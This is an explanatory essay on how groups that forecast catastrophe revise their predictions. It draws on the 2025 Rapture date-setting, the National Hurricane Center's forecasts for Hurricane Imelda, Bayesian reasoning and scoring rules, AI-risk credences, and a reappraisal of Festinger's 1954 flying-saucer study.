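# How Groups That Expect Catastrophe Keep Their Forecasts Open to Revision

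## Forecasts of catastrophe and what it takes to revise them

A forecast of catastrophe is a claim that some disaster will happen, or probably will, within a stated time. Prophetic movements make such forecasts, and so do weather services, epidemic planners, climate scientists and researchers who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to become dangerous. People act on these forecasts by evacuating, storing food, changing careers or asking governments for money and new laws. A group that acts on a forecast has to take it seriously but also revise it when the evidence changes. These demands can conflict, and groups differ a good deal in how well they meet both.

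### Two predictions from September 2025

Joshua Mhlakela, a South African pastor, predicted that the Rapture would come on 23 or 24 September 2025. Some Christians believe that in the Rapture the faithful will rise to heaven at Christ's second coming, and many of them expect disaster for those who remain. Videos about the prediction spread across TikTok, according to Axios' *Why TikTok is freaking out over a Rapture* (2025), but both days passed without the Rapture.

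A few days later, Mhlakela told followers to add 13 days, saying the original date had ignored the older Julian calendar. ChurchLeaders' *Pastor Who Gave New Rapture Dates Is 'One of the Biggest Scumbags'* (2025) reported that he was "a billion percent sure" of the new dates in early October and would not apologise, because he said the message had not been wrong. Those dates passed too. A year later, after several more changes of date, Mhlakela was predicting the Rapture for 12–13 October 2026 and said visions had revealed another calendar error, according to IBTimes UK's *Pastor Tells His Audience 'You Are About to See the Lord'* (2026).

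Other promoters of the September date behaved differently. WORD FM's *Pastors apologize after false rapture predictions fail to materialize* quoted one, Salemigwe, who admitted he had misread Scripture to fit the date and gave up setting dates. Tilahun Desalegn, an Australian pastor, had promised to post a public apology if the rapture did not happen that day, and he did.

On 26 September, two days after Mhlakela's first deadline, the US National Hurricane Center issued its first forecast for a patch of disturbed weather near eastern Cuba that later became Hurricane Imelda. *Potential Tropical Cyclone Nine Discussion Number 1* (2025) forecast a storm at or near hurricane strength as it approached the southeastern coast of the United States, and placed it roughly 50 miles from Charleston, South Carolina, in five days. The forecaster, Cangialosi, called confidence in the positions for days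 four and five "very low" and explained that they depended on the storm's speed. A trough of low pressure over the United States would draw a fast-moving storm inland, but if the storm moved slowly, Hurricane Humberto, farther east, would weaken the winds steering it, and it would stall near the coast or drift out to sea.

The governor of South Carolina declared a state of emergency the same day. Twelve hours after the first forecast, the next forecaster predicted in the National Hurricane Center's *Potential Tropical Cyclone Nine Discussion Number 3* (2025) that the storm would stay offshore and make a slow turn to the east, but noted that some computer models still showed it making landfall. By the afternoon of 28 September the center expected a sharp turn out to sea. The center's *Tropical Storm Imelda Discussion Number 9* (2025) told coastal residents that the risk of significant wind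 was decreasing, and gave the "recent large track changes" as a reason for low confidence in the long-range forecast. In 48 hours the projected position for the afternoon of 1 October had moved about 500 miles.

South Carolina lifted its emergency on 29 September. Imelda turned sharply east and passed very close to Bermuda on the night of 1 October, according to the Weather Prediction Center's *Hurricane Imelda*. Brad Reinhart, a senior specialist at the National Hurricane Center, pointed out afterwards in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* that the center "never explicitly predicted landfall", though its early forecasts put the storm closer to the coast than it came.

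This comparison favors the weather office. Its forecasters had satellites, research aircraft and physical models, while Mhlakela relied on dreams. They were also looking only five days ahead, and nobody's salvation depended on the result. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference comes from good practice and how much from an easier subject. Most groups that expect catastrophe fall somewhere between the two. A climate scientist or an AI forecaster has evidence and methods, but may wait years or decades for an outcome.

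### Terms

- A *forecast* is a claim about a future event that states the event, the period and a probability: for example, a 70% chance that a tropical storm will form in a given stretch of ocean within 48 hours.
- A *revision* is a change to a forecast in response to evidence or to a corrected error. The hurricane center revised Imelda's track as new aircraft readings and model runs came in.
- A *disconfirmation* is an outcome that the forecaster said would not happen, or the absence of one that the forecaster said would. The morning of 25 September 2025, with Mhlakela's followers still on earth, was a disconfirmation.
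- The *median date* is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened, and the *modal year* is the single year the forecaster thinks most likely. Suppose a volcanologist gives an eruption a 10% chance of coming in 2030, 20% in 2031, 12% in 2032 and 8% in 2033, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over later years and the possibility that it never comes. The modal year is 2031. The median date is the end of 2033.
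- *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.
- A *false alarm* is a warning that the event does not follow. If the event in question is a hurricane striking South Carolina, the emergency of 26 September was a false alarm.

People often confuse the median of a forecast with its mode. The volcanologist gave a 70% chance of no eruption by the end of 2031, but if none has occurred by then, a newspaper may well report that the prediction failed.

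Mhlakela's new date is also a hard case for the definition of revision. He claimed to have corrected an error, the use of the wrong calendar, so the new date appears to be a revision like any other. It seems worse than the hurricane center's revisions, partly because the error came to light only after the first date had failed. Mike Winger, a Christian apologist quoted by ChurchLeaders, also observed that Jewish people set their feasts by the Hebrew calendar, so the Julian one was irrelevant, and that Mhlakela had earlier described the Rapture as 14 days away, which leaves no room for a calendar mix-up. Finally, Mhlakela was no less confident after the mistake, though someone who has just found a serious error in a calculation would ordinarily trust the next one a little less.

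Salemigwe dropped the date and now expects the Second Coming "at any time". That forecast is more modest, and arguably more honest, but a day passing without the event can no longer show it to be wrong.

### Why disaster forecasts resist revision

Disasters are rare, so people who forecast them usually get little feedback, but the hurricane center can check its calibration quickly because it forecasts so often. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, counted 664 forecasts in 2025 of whether a storm would form in some part of the Atlantic. The two-day forecasts were generally well calibrated, but storms formed more often than predicted when seven-day forecasts gave chances of 10–30%. Nobody can run this check on a forecast of nuclear war. Even for a disaster with a substantial yearly probability, a decade of observation provides little evidence. Someone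 who puts the probability at 5% a year should expect ten years without the disaster about 60% of the time, and someone who puts it at 1% should expect them about 90% of the time, so ten quiet years would be consistent with either estimate.

A quiet year is also ambiguous, because the forecaster may have been wrong, the danger may have been real but avoided by luck, or the warning may have worked. Imelda is a clearer case because nothing South Carolina did could have turned the storm. But suppose engineers warn that a dam will fail within five years, and the owners reinforce it. If the dam stands, the engineers will say that the repair saved it, and a critic will say that it was never going to fail. The engineers could have avoided some of this ambiguity by making two forecasts at the start, one with the repair and one without, though the second would still go untested.

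People who believe a forecast may have staked a great deal on it. ChurchLeaders reported that some of those who expected the September Rapture sold all their possessions. Others left their jobs. For these people, a change in the forecast means they made those sacrifices for nothing. Less dramatic stakes also matter, such as a career in the field, a reputation for having seen the danger early, or a circle of friends who all share the worry. All of these affect how welcome a revision will be, though not whether the forecast is true.

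If an agency admits an error, the public may trust its next warning less, so the agency may keep quiet about a change it has already made in private. This worry is partly reasonable, because people cannot easily plan around a forecast that changes with every new model run. For that reason, Cangialosi and colleagues measure how much the center's track forecasts change from one issue to the next, as well as how far they miss. But a forecaster who simply does not want to admit a mistake can also claim to be avoiding confusion, and outsiders can find it hard to tell the two motives apart.

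### Practices that might help

Six practices recur among groups that try to keep their forecasts open to revision. We have to judge from the evidence whether they work, and for whom.

A *forecast record* is a dated, public list of past forecasts that anyone can compare with outcomes. The National Hurricane Center publishes a database of its track and intensity errors from 1970 to 2025. When it issues a special advisory between regular ones, it still keeps and scores the original forecast. One reason to keep a written record is that people misremember their past beliefs in ways that suit them. Sakakibara and Ozono, in *When Prophecy Failed in July 2025, Japan*, surveyed 318 Japanese adults two days before and five days after 5 July 2025, the day of a widely publicised disaster prophecy. Afterwards, people recalled having believed it less, worried less and prepared less than they had reported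 at the time. Strong believers also extended the period in which a disaster would count as fulfilling the prophecy.

*Scoring by outsiders* means that someone other than the forecaster compares the record with what happened. The hurricane center mostly scores its own forecasts. Cangialosi and Papin, who signed the first Imelda discussion and the one of 28 September, also wrote the season's verification report with two others. They were candid that track errors were much larger for Imelda than for the season's stronger storms. The public record lets others check the center's forecasts too. *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review*, from the weather site The Eyewall, found that the center's Imelda errors still beat its five-year average at 36 to 60 hours ahead. Both findings can be true because 2025 was a good year for track forecasts.

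A score needs something to compare against. The center calculates its skill as

$$s = 100 \times \frac{e_b - e_f}{e_b}$$

where *e_f* is the error of the forecast and *e_b* the error of a simple baseline, a model that has the storm's recent motion and past storms to go on but no information about the current atmosphere. At 48 hours the center's average miss in the Atlantic in 2025 was about 53 nautical miles, and its skill was 72%, which implies that the baseline missed by around 190. For a rare catastrophe, people may disagree about the baseline as much as about the forecast.

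An *advance test* is a statement, made beforehand, of the observation that would change the forecast or the plan. Cangialosi's account of the fast storm and the slow storm comes close to one, because anyone who read it on 26 September knew which development would send Imelda inland and which would send it out to sea. Desalegn's promise committed the pastor to a response once the date failed, but it included no earlier sign that might have changed the prediction.

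A *scheduled review* is a date set in advance on which the forecaster must reconsider the forecast. The hurricane center issues a new forecast every six hours, whether or not anything has happened, so changing a storm's predicted track is not an admission of error. For a forecast about the 2040s, someone has to choose the interval, and it is tempting to reopen the question only when the news is favourable.

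*Separating forecasters from campaigners* keeps the people who estimate a danger apart from those who urge others to act on it. Mhlakela did both, but in South Carolina the center forecast and Governor Henry McMaster decided. In *Governor McMaster Declares State of Emergency for South Carolina* (2025), a release from the governor's office, McMaster conceded that the storm's arrival, speed and intensity were hard to predict, then said "we do know" that it would bring significant wind, heavy rain and flooding to the whole state. That day the center wrote only of a threat and a risk. Because they spoke separately, a reader could notice the difference, and the center could change its forecast track without taking back the governor's words.

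*Preparing without requiring belief* means choosing precautions that make sense even to people who doubt the forecast. Before Tropical Storm Imelda, the governor's office asked residents to review their plans and store three days of water and food, which would keep for the next storm. When the track shifted, the state returned to normal operations, and nobody had to renounce a belief. *Governor Henry McMaster Rescinds State of Emergency for Tropical Storm Imelda* (2025), the office's second release, reminded people that hurricane season was not over. Selling everything one owns, by contrast, makes sense only to someone certain of the date, and it is very hard to undo.

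### What each kind of evidence can show

Research on these questions varies in quality and comes from fields whose researchers rarely read one another's work, though each kind of evidence has gaps that another may fill. The best-known case is the 1954 flood prophecy described in the book *When Prophecy Fails*. Later research has called that study's claims into question, as The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reported.

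| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probability theory | How far an observation should move a forecast, given the forecaster's assumptions | Whether the assumptions are right, and whether people reason this way |
| Observation of groups | What members do and say as a date approaches and passes | How typical the group is, and how far the observers influenced it |
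| Long historical records | What became of movements and their dates over decades | The fate of groups that dissolved without leaving records |
| Experiments | Whether a practice causes people to revise more or better | Whether the effect survives when jobs and friendships are at stake |
| Verified forecast records | Accuracy and calibration over hundreds of forecasts | Skill at events that have happened once or never |
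| Case histories of agencies | How officials decided, and what a disaster that did not arrive as expected cost them | What would have happened had they decided otherwise |
| Published revisions | When forecasters moved, how far, and the reasons they gave | Whether those were the real reasons, and whether the new forecast is better |
| Expert panels | The range of informed opinion and the points of disagreement | Which of the experts, if any, is right |

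## What probability theory requires of a revised forecast

Probability theory gives a rule for how far an observation should change a person's opinion about whether a danger is real, provided the person first says what they would expect to see if it were real and what they would expect if it were not. No one can work out from the theory alone whether the danger is real.

### Learning from quiet years

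For a hypothesis *H* and a piece of evidence *E*, Bayes' rule is

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

*P(H)* is the *credence* (degree of belief, written as a probability) in the hypothesis before the evidence arrives. *P(E | H)* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and *P(E)* is the probability of the evidence averaged over all the hypotheses.

Suppose a geologist is studying a slope above some villages. The geologist has 50% credence that the slope is unstable, in which case a landslide has a 20% chance of happening each year, and 50% that it is sound and will never slide. A year passes quietly. An unstable slope had an 80% chance of staying put and a sound one was certain to, so the probability of a quiet year was 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. The credence in instability falls to 0.4/0.9, or 44%. After five quiet years it is

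$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8^5}{0.5 \times 0.8^5 + 0.5} \approx 0.25$$

The chance of a landslide in the coming year has meanwhile dropped from 10% to 5%. The geologist's credence that the slope is unstable would fall less if unstable slopes were less likely to slide each year. If that yearly chance were 2%, five quiet years would lower the credence only to 47%.

People are bad at revising a probability after a fruitless wait or search. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) asked students to imagine waiting for a bus late at night in a city where 60% of routes are still running. If the bus is running, it is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. If no bus has come, the probability that it will should be 5/9 after five minutes, 3/7 after fifteen and 1/5 after twenty-five. None of the 61 students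 gave the correct probabilities for either the bus or a matching problem about a letter lost in a desk. Many kept the original probability throughout, as if it were a fixed property of the desk.

While the overall credence that the bus will come falls, the chance that it will come in the *next* five minutes rises from 1/10 to 1/5. So people waiting out a prophecy with a fixed time window can reasonably grow more nervous about tomorrow and more doubtful of the prophecy at the same time.

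### Revisions that a forecaster can see coming

A popular summary of Bayesian reasoning is that a forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should already have made it. Denain and Steinhardt, in *Beliefs Across Time*, give the example of someone who every Monday forecasts an 80% chance of rain that Friday, and every Tuesday lowers it to 20%. It cannot rain on both 80% and 20% of those Fridays, and after a few weeks the forecaster ought to notice the pattern and change Monday's number.

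But the summary is not quite right. At the start, the geologist is 90% sure that credence in an unstable slope will be lower in a year's time, and has no reason to lower it now. The other 10% is the chance of a landslide, which would send the credence to 100%:

$$0.9 \times 44.4\% + 0.1 \times 100\% = 50\%$$

The average revision a forecaster expects must be zero, though the direction of the actual revision may be easy to guess. Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025) derive this from the law of total probability in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*. They argue that if merely thinking about possible future evidence changes a forecaster's mind, the original forecast was faulty or incomplete.

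In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the same result to argue that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence in something will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. He applied the idea to his own report, which had given a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant AI systems would exist by then, implying about an 8% chance of catastrophe if the systems were built. Carlsmith realised that he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% chance would warrant when he met such systems, so the 5% was too low. Any group can run this check by imagining that the evidence it expects has already arrived and asking whether its present forecast allows for the opinion it would then hold.

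The check works only if the later opinion will be a response to evidence. Carlsmith gives the exception of a person with a phobia of flying, who knows that a crash will seem more likely once on board but should not raise today's estimate for that reason. Philosophers use cases like this against a principle called Reflection, under which people should treat their future selves as experts. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs asks what the cases mean for Bayesian updating more generally. Someone about to join a group that puts heavy pressure on its members is in much the same position as the nervous flyer.

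Because the expected change in a forecast must be zero, evidence also cannot count in only one direction. Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, takes an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how the courts reasoned. The courts took an imprisoned woman's fear as proof of her guilt, and took her calm as proof too. But if fear makes guilt more likely, calm must make it less likely. A group that would treat an outbreak as proof of a coming pandemic has to treat a year without outbreaks as at least slight evidence against a pandemic.

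### Why a date can recede without evasion

Now suppose the geologist is certain that the slope is unstable and puts the chance of a landslide at 10% every year. The median wait is the number of years *n* for which 0.9ⁿ = 0.5:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.9} \approx 6.6$$

At the start of 2030 the median date is in the middle of 2036. If five years pass without a landslide, the median wait at the start of 2035 is still 6.6 years, so the median date is in the middle of 2041. The date has moved back a year every year although the geologist's view of the slope has not changed, and a journalist who had kept both forecasts might well suspect the geologist of stalling.

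This drift does not break the rule about average revisions, which applies to probabilities and mean dates but not to medians. The mean wait is ten years. There is a 10% chance of a landslide in year one and a 90% chance of a quiet year, after which the mean date will be eleven years from the start. The average of the two dates, weighted by their probabilities, is still ten years (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 11 = 10).

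How far the median date moves depends on the geologist's assumptions. If the geologist is sure the landslide will happen within ten years and thinks it equally likely in each of them, five quiet years make the median date only two and a half years later. If the geologist gives equal odds to a 20% and a 5% yearly chance, five quiet years make it about seven and a half years later, because they are also evidence for the lower rate. Quiet years alone never make a median date earlier, so AI forecasters who in 2026 moved their median dates earlier must have been responding to something else.

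The geologist differs from someone who changes a failed prediction to protect it mostly in what each said beforehand. The geologist gave five quiet years a 59% chance. Mhlakela's Rapture prediction ruled out an ordinary 25 September, so the new date could not follow from it. The geologist also kept the same event and the same yearly chance, and any outsider could have calculated the 2035 forecast in 2030. The Japanese believers who extended the period of the July 2025 prophecy after it had passed fail that test.

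Forecasters who assume a constant yearly risk of catastrophe should still lower their estimate of that risk after enough quiet years. If the risk is 10% a year, the chance of 20 quiet years in a row is 12%, and the chance of 44 is less than 1%. Someone who has said for four decades that the catastrophe is "about seven years" away probably has the rate wrong, and if they never considered a lower one, that was an error in the original forecast.

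### A test for too much movement

An outsider who knows nothing about slopes can still look for signs of bad updating. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, built a test that needs only the forecaster's sequence of probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, write each probability as a number between 0 and 1, square every change and add up the squares until the answer is known. If *p* is the starting probability, a rational forecaster's expected total is

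$$E\left[\sum_t (p_{t+1} - p_t)^2\right] = p(1-p)$$

The final credence is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). A rational forecaster expects the next revision to average zero, whatever the earlier ones were, so the revisions are uncorrelated and their expected squares add up to that variance.

Take the question of whether the 10%-a-year slope will slide within three years. The starting probability is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%.

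| What happens | Probability | Credence at each step | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No landslide | 72.9% | 27.1%, 19%, 10%, 0% | 0.025 |
| Landslide in year one | 10% | 27.1%, 100% | 0.531 |
| Landslide in year two | 9% | 27.1%, 19%, 100% | 0.663 |
| Landslide in year three | 8.1% | 27.1%, 19%, 10%, 100% | 0.825 |

Weighted by their probabilities, the totals average 0.198, which is 0.271 × 0.729.

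The first row shows why the test cannot identify a single stubborn forecaster. If no disaster comes, someone who updates perfectly will move very little, and so will someone who ignores the evidence. Too much movement is easier to detect. Augenblick and Rabin prove in the 2019 working-paper version that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69. Denain and Steinhardt calculate that a well-calibrated forecaster has less than a one-in-a-million chance of going back and forth ten times between 20% and 80%.

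Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers tended to revise too much. On average their forecasts moved 20% more than their gains in certainty warranted, a larger excess than plausible reporting errors could explain. But these volunteers had not sold a house or joined a movement because of a forecast, so they are a poor guide to how people who have done so revise their beliefs.

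The test also does not carry over directly to forecasts of dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that if we don't know how uncertain a forecaster was, any sequence of expected values, however wild, could be quite likely for a rational one. Counting how often an expert has moved a mean date therefore shows little by itself, and a median date can drift even when the forecaster is rational.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

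A forecaster can update consistently and still be wrong about the world, which can be discovered only by comparing forecasts with outcomes. The *Brier score* makes this comparison by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not.

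The Brier score is *proper*, meaning that forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by stating what they believe. For someone who believes 30%, saying 30% gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Saying 10% to seem calm raises it to 0.25, and saying 60% to get people's attention raises it to 0.30. In general, misstating a belief by *d* adds *d*² to the expected score.

Scoring forecasts does little to reward accuracy when the event can happen at most once. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 10% chance in the coming decade, another gives it 1%, and the first is exactly right. There is a 90% chance that no disaster happens, and the second forecaster then gets the better Brier score, 0.0001 against 0.01 (lower is better). The first forecaster would score better on average over many such decades, but nobody will see that many.

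Seismologists partly get around this by pooling data from many places, which isn't possible for a catastrophe that would strike the whole world at once. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) tests whether a score could distinguish two forecasts when each of 2,000 to 20,000 cells has an earthquake probability of 0.001, so that between two and twenty earthquakes are expected in total. It recommends making this check before any observations come in.

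*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) favors a logarithmic score for rare events such as droughts in Britain. The penalty is −ln *p* when an event given probability *p* happens, so in the example a disaster would give the first forecaster a penalty of 2.3 and the second 4.6. The Brier scores, 0.81 and 0.98, are much closer together. If there is no disaster, the forecaster who said 1% also gets the better logarithmic score.

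Lerch and colleagues show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) that judging forecasts only on the occasions when a catastrophe happened makes any proper score improper, meaning that it no longer reliably rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. Someone who predicts disaster every year will score very well on those occasions, because the selection removes all the false alarms. Lerch and colleagues trace the worry back to Bernoulli, who argued in 1713 that even a very foolish prediction might win praise if the rare event happened to occur.

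### Lowering a forecast without dropping the preparations

A group may resist lowering its forecast for fear that its precautions will go too. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain the rule that meteorologists use to link the two. Precautions cost *C* whether or not the disaster comes. Without them, the disaster causes a loss *L* with probability *p*, so the expected loss is *pL*. Precautions are cheaper on average when *C* is less than *pL*, which gives

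$$\text{act if } p > \frac{C}{L}$$

In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith treat the fable as a problem of this kind. If losing part of the flock is twenty times as bad for the villagers as a run up the hill, they should run whenever the chance of a wolf is above 5%. When the chance is only just above that, they will find no wolf about nineteen times out of twenty, but running is still the right decision.

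Two villages lie below the slope that may or may not be unstable. The upper village can protect itself only by moving everyone out, at a yearly cost of 8% of what a landslide would destroy. The lower village need only keep people away from its edge, at a yearly cost of 2%. At the start, the chance of a landslide in the coming year is 10%, so both should act. After two quiet years the chance is 7.8%, and the upper village can go home. The lower village should keep people away from its edge until ten quiet years have passed, when the chance drops to 1.9%. The geologist can therefore halve the forecast in public without anyone in the lower village changing anything. Both villages can write down their stopping points at the outset, which gives each of them a test set in advance.

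The rule minimises average losses, but people may care more about the worst case. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) considers a hazard that strikes one day in thirty, with precautions that cost a tenth of the loss. Average losses were lowest when the system raised false alarms on about 8% of quiet days, while losses in an unusually bad month were lowest at about 23%. A village that could never recover from a landslide may therefore want more warnings than the rule recommends, though its lower tolerance for loss gives the geologist no reason to raise the forecast probability of a landslide.

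### Where the arithmetic runs out

Palmer and Richardson assume that the loss, *L*, has a numerical value, even when it includes human suffering. For the end of civilisation, people may disagree about that value by many orders of magnitude. A large enough *L* also pushes the threshold so close to zero that any probability justifies the precaution. A group can then revise its forecast freely because no revision will affect its plans, but it has little reason to get the forecast right. It would do better to state the probability at which it would stop taking the precaution.

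Very small probabilities cause a related problem. Carlsmith imagines someone pressed for the chance that the next president will be a potato, who says one in 10⁵⁰ and then changes it to one in 10⁴⁰. The answers differ by a factor of ten billion, and the person has no real grounds for either. A very small estimate also implies near certainty that one will never see strong evidence against it, and few people who dismiss a danger have considered whether they are that sure. Carlsmith works through a sceptic's estimate of one in five million for an AI catastrophe, and finds that it allows at most a 0.01% chance of ever seeing evidence that would raise the estimate to 0.2%.

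Disagreement about the model is probably the most serious difficulty, because two people can apply Bayes' rule to the same starting credence and the same observations and reach different credences. Suppose a second geologist thinks that an unstable slope will hold until engineers fill a reservoir at its foot in eight years. This geologist expected five quiet years whether or not the slope would eventually fail, so they don't change the forecast, while the first geologist has dropped from 50% to 25%. The second geologist's view could be an excuse, but it is easier to take seriously if the geologist stated it at the start and said how many quiet years after the filling would count against it.

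*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* points out that, for asteroid impacts, years without an impact are direct evidence about the rate and eventually outweigh people's initial beliefs. For something that has never happened, people may disagree about which model the data should inform. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, conclude that governments should not base policy on estimates of AI existential risk. Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stated probabilities at least let others track who has been accurate about AI progress. That is a fair reason to write numbers down, but being right about near-term progress does not settle whose model of the catastrophe is right.

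A group that cannot agree on one number could state a range instead. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. If a precaution is worthwhile above 10%, the whole range supports it, and the group can act before resolving its disagreement about the other sides. If the threshold is 50%, the range does not settle the matter, and someone has to check those sides.

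## Groups watched as their predicted date passed

When a group predicts a catastrophe by a certain date and the date passes without one, the forecast was wrong, and there is little left to calculate with Bayes' rule. Social scientists have observed only a handful of groups in person as this happened, and the most famous of these studies is now the hardest to trust.

### Dorothy Martin's flood

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, near Chicago, believed that beings from other planets were sending her messages through automatic writing, in which a spirit supposedly guides the writer's hand. According to these messages, a great flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her most important converts were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State's student health center, and his wife Lillian, who ran a discussion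 group about UFOs and the occult in East Lansing. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter learned of the prophecy from a newspaper and joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers.

Festinger and his colleagues expected the failure of the prophecy to strengthen the group's belief and lead its members to seek recruits. They based this on what Festinger called *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs contradict each other or their actions, which pushes them to remove the contradiction. Someone who has given up a job because of a flood that never came can either admit that the sacrifice was for nothing, which is painful, or find a reason why the prophecy was true after all. That reason is easier to believe when other people believe it too, so members have a motive to recruit.

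The psychologists did not expect this of everyone who makes a bad prediction. They set five conditions, which Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins (1983), in *When the Bombs Drop*, summarise in a study of another group:

1. The believers hold the belief with deep conviction, and it affects what they do.
2. They have taken steps because of it that are hard to undo.
3. The prediction is specific enough for events to refute it.
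4. The evidence that it failed is undeniable.
5. The believers have the support of other believers.

*When Prophecy Fails* (Festinger, Riecken and Schachter, 1956) describes how Martin's followers practised a password for boarding a flying saucer ("I left my hat at home"), removed all the metal from their clothes and hurried into the backyard several times to meet it. Early on the morning of 21 December, Martin received what became known as the Christmas message, which said that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Members who had refused most interviews now contacted reporters themselves and announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve, hoping that the spacemen were only late.

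The psychologists took this sudden desire for publicity as their main evidence. They wrote that Martin and the Laugheads came through with their faith "firm, unshaken and lasting", and they blamed the group's breakup on its legal troubles. Martin fled the Chicago area under threat of being committed to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads had to fight for custody of their children.

### What Kelly found in the notes

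Lyman explained in *The Spectator* that Festinger's family donated a box of his notes on condition that it stay sealed for 70 years, and that the seal expired in 2025. *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) compared the book with what the observers wrote at the time.

Martin's group began recruiting months before the flood was due. In April and May 1954 Martin wrote down several messages telling her to spread the news, and another message told Lillian Laughead to send copies to every flying saucer club in the country that she could reach. Fifty or more editors and publishers received Charles Laughead's first announcement. Festinger and his co-authors thought none of them had printed it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of *Roundhouse*, a UFO magazine, along with a plan for a book of Martin's teachings. Festinger and Schachter had watched Charles Laughead tell five teenage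 boys that only 144,000 people would be saved: "You see, that's pretty select, isn't it?"

Kelly also found that *When Prophecy Fails* interprets similar events in opposite ways. In early December a salesman of cemetery lots came to the house, and Martin and a follower explained the prophecy to him for over an hour. On 18 December Martin lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half. The book treats the first conversation as evidence that the group did little recruiting and the second as evidence that it was trying hard to recruit.

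Some of Kelly's most vivid evidence is weaker than it looks. Riecken wrote on 18 December that newspaper coverage had led to "a great deal of proselytizing", but the saucers had already failed to arrive when expected, so the psychologists could say the proselytizing followed a disappointment. Kelly replies that a theory with such a movable starting point can fit almost anything. The letters and articles from the spring to the autumn do not have this problem, and they rule out the book's picture of a nearly silent group, though not a modest increase in recruiting after 21 December. Kelly suggests that before that date, members expected to leave the planet and had more pressing things to do than talk to newspapers that mocked them, and that afterwards they wanted to give their side.

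Kelly's account of the night itself is more damaging to the study. Members called Riecken "Brother Henry" and believed he had a special spiritual rank. When no saucer came, Martin offered a first message to explain the failure. Riecken called it "pretty dense" and walked out, and Charles Laughead followed him. Riecken told Laughead that he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Laughead answered at length, saying that he had "cut every bridge" and "can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back inside and announced that his own doubts were gone. Festinger noted that Martin brightened at once and started writing the Christmas message.

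Laughead's speech is a clear statement of dissonance, but he made it at the request of Riecken, a psychologist. Martin might well have found a satisfactory explanation without Riecken, since she had already tried one, but nobody can know. Elizabeth Williams, a paid observer, also influenced the group. She told the Laugheads that she had dreamed of a luminous man rescuing her from a flood, and Martin took her arrival as independent confirmation of the prophecy. By The Debrief's count, the researchers and their observers made up a third of the group.

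The revival did not last. Marsh Ray, an observer who first visited on Christmas Day, found no leadership and no organised recruiting. In 1955 Martin told *The Saucerian*, another UFO magazine, that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", and Charles Laughead suggested that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted". Within two years Martin told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. Kelly found no defence of the flood prediction or the Christmas message in the 24 volumes of her later teachings.

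### What Martin gave up and what she kept

Kelly calls Martin's statement to *The Saucerian* a recantation. The Debrief judged it more nuanced than an admission of error, and that seems right. Martin had sent people into a backyard in December to meet a spacecraft, so the belief she described in the statement was not the one she had held at the time. The Japanese adults who remembered having believed less in the July 2025 prophecy than they had reported before the date did much the same. Describing a past belief inaccurately may reduce dissonance, though not in the way Festinger predicted.

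Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on recruiting was narrow and that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO belief after the failure. All three later studied alien messages in Latin America with the occult writer George Hunt Williamson. The Laugheads waited for another saucer in May 1955, this time because a rival medium had told them to expect it. Martin renamed herself Sister Thedra, taught at Mount Shasta in California and attracted new followers, who collected her teachings after her death. At least one of her later students, Nina Lee Wilkins, continued to channel Sananda, the space being who had supposedly warned Martin of the flood. Wilkins had apparently never heard of the failed prophecy.

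Kelly answers that Martin, the Laugheads and many others in their circle believed in alien messages before December 1954, and that only belief in the flood prophecy counts. The psychologists used the same standard when they did not expect the disappointed followers of a Jewish messiah to give up Judaism.

Both sides have a point. Martin dropped the forecast and later said she had no power to set dates, so she revised much more than Mhlakela has. But she corrected only that one forecast. She trusted its source as much as before and didn't ask why it had been so wrong.

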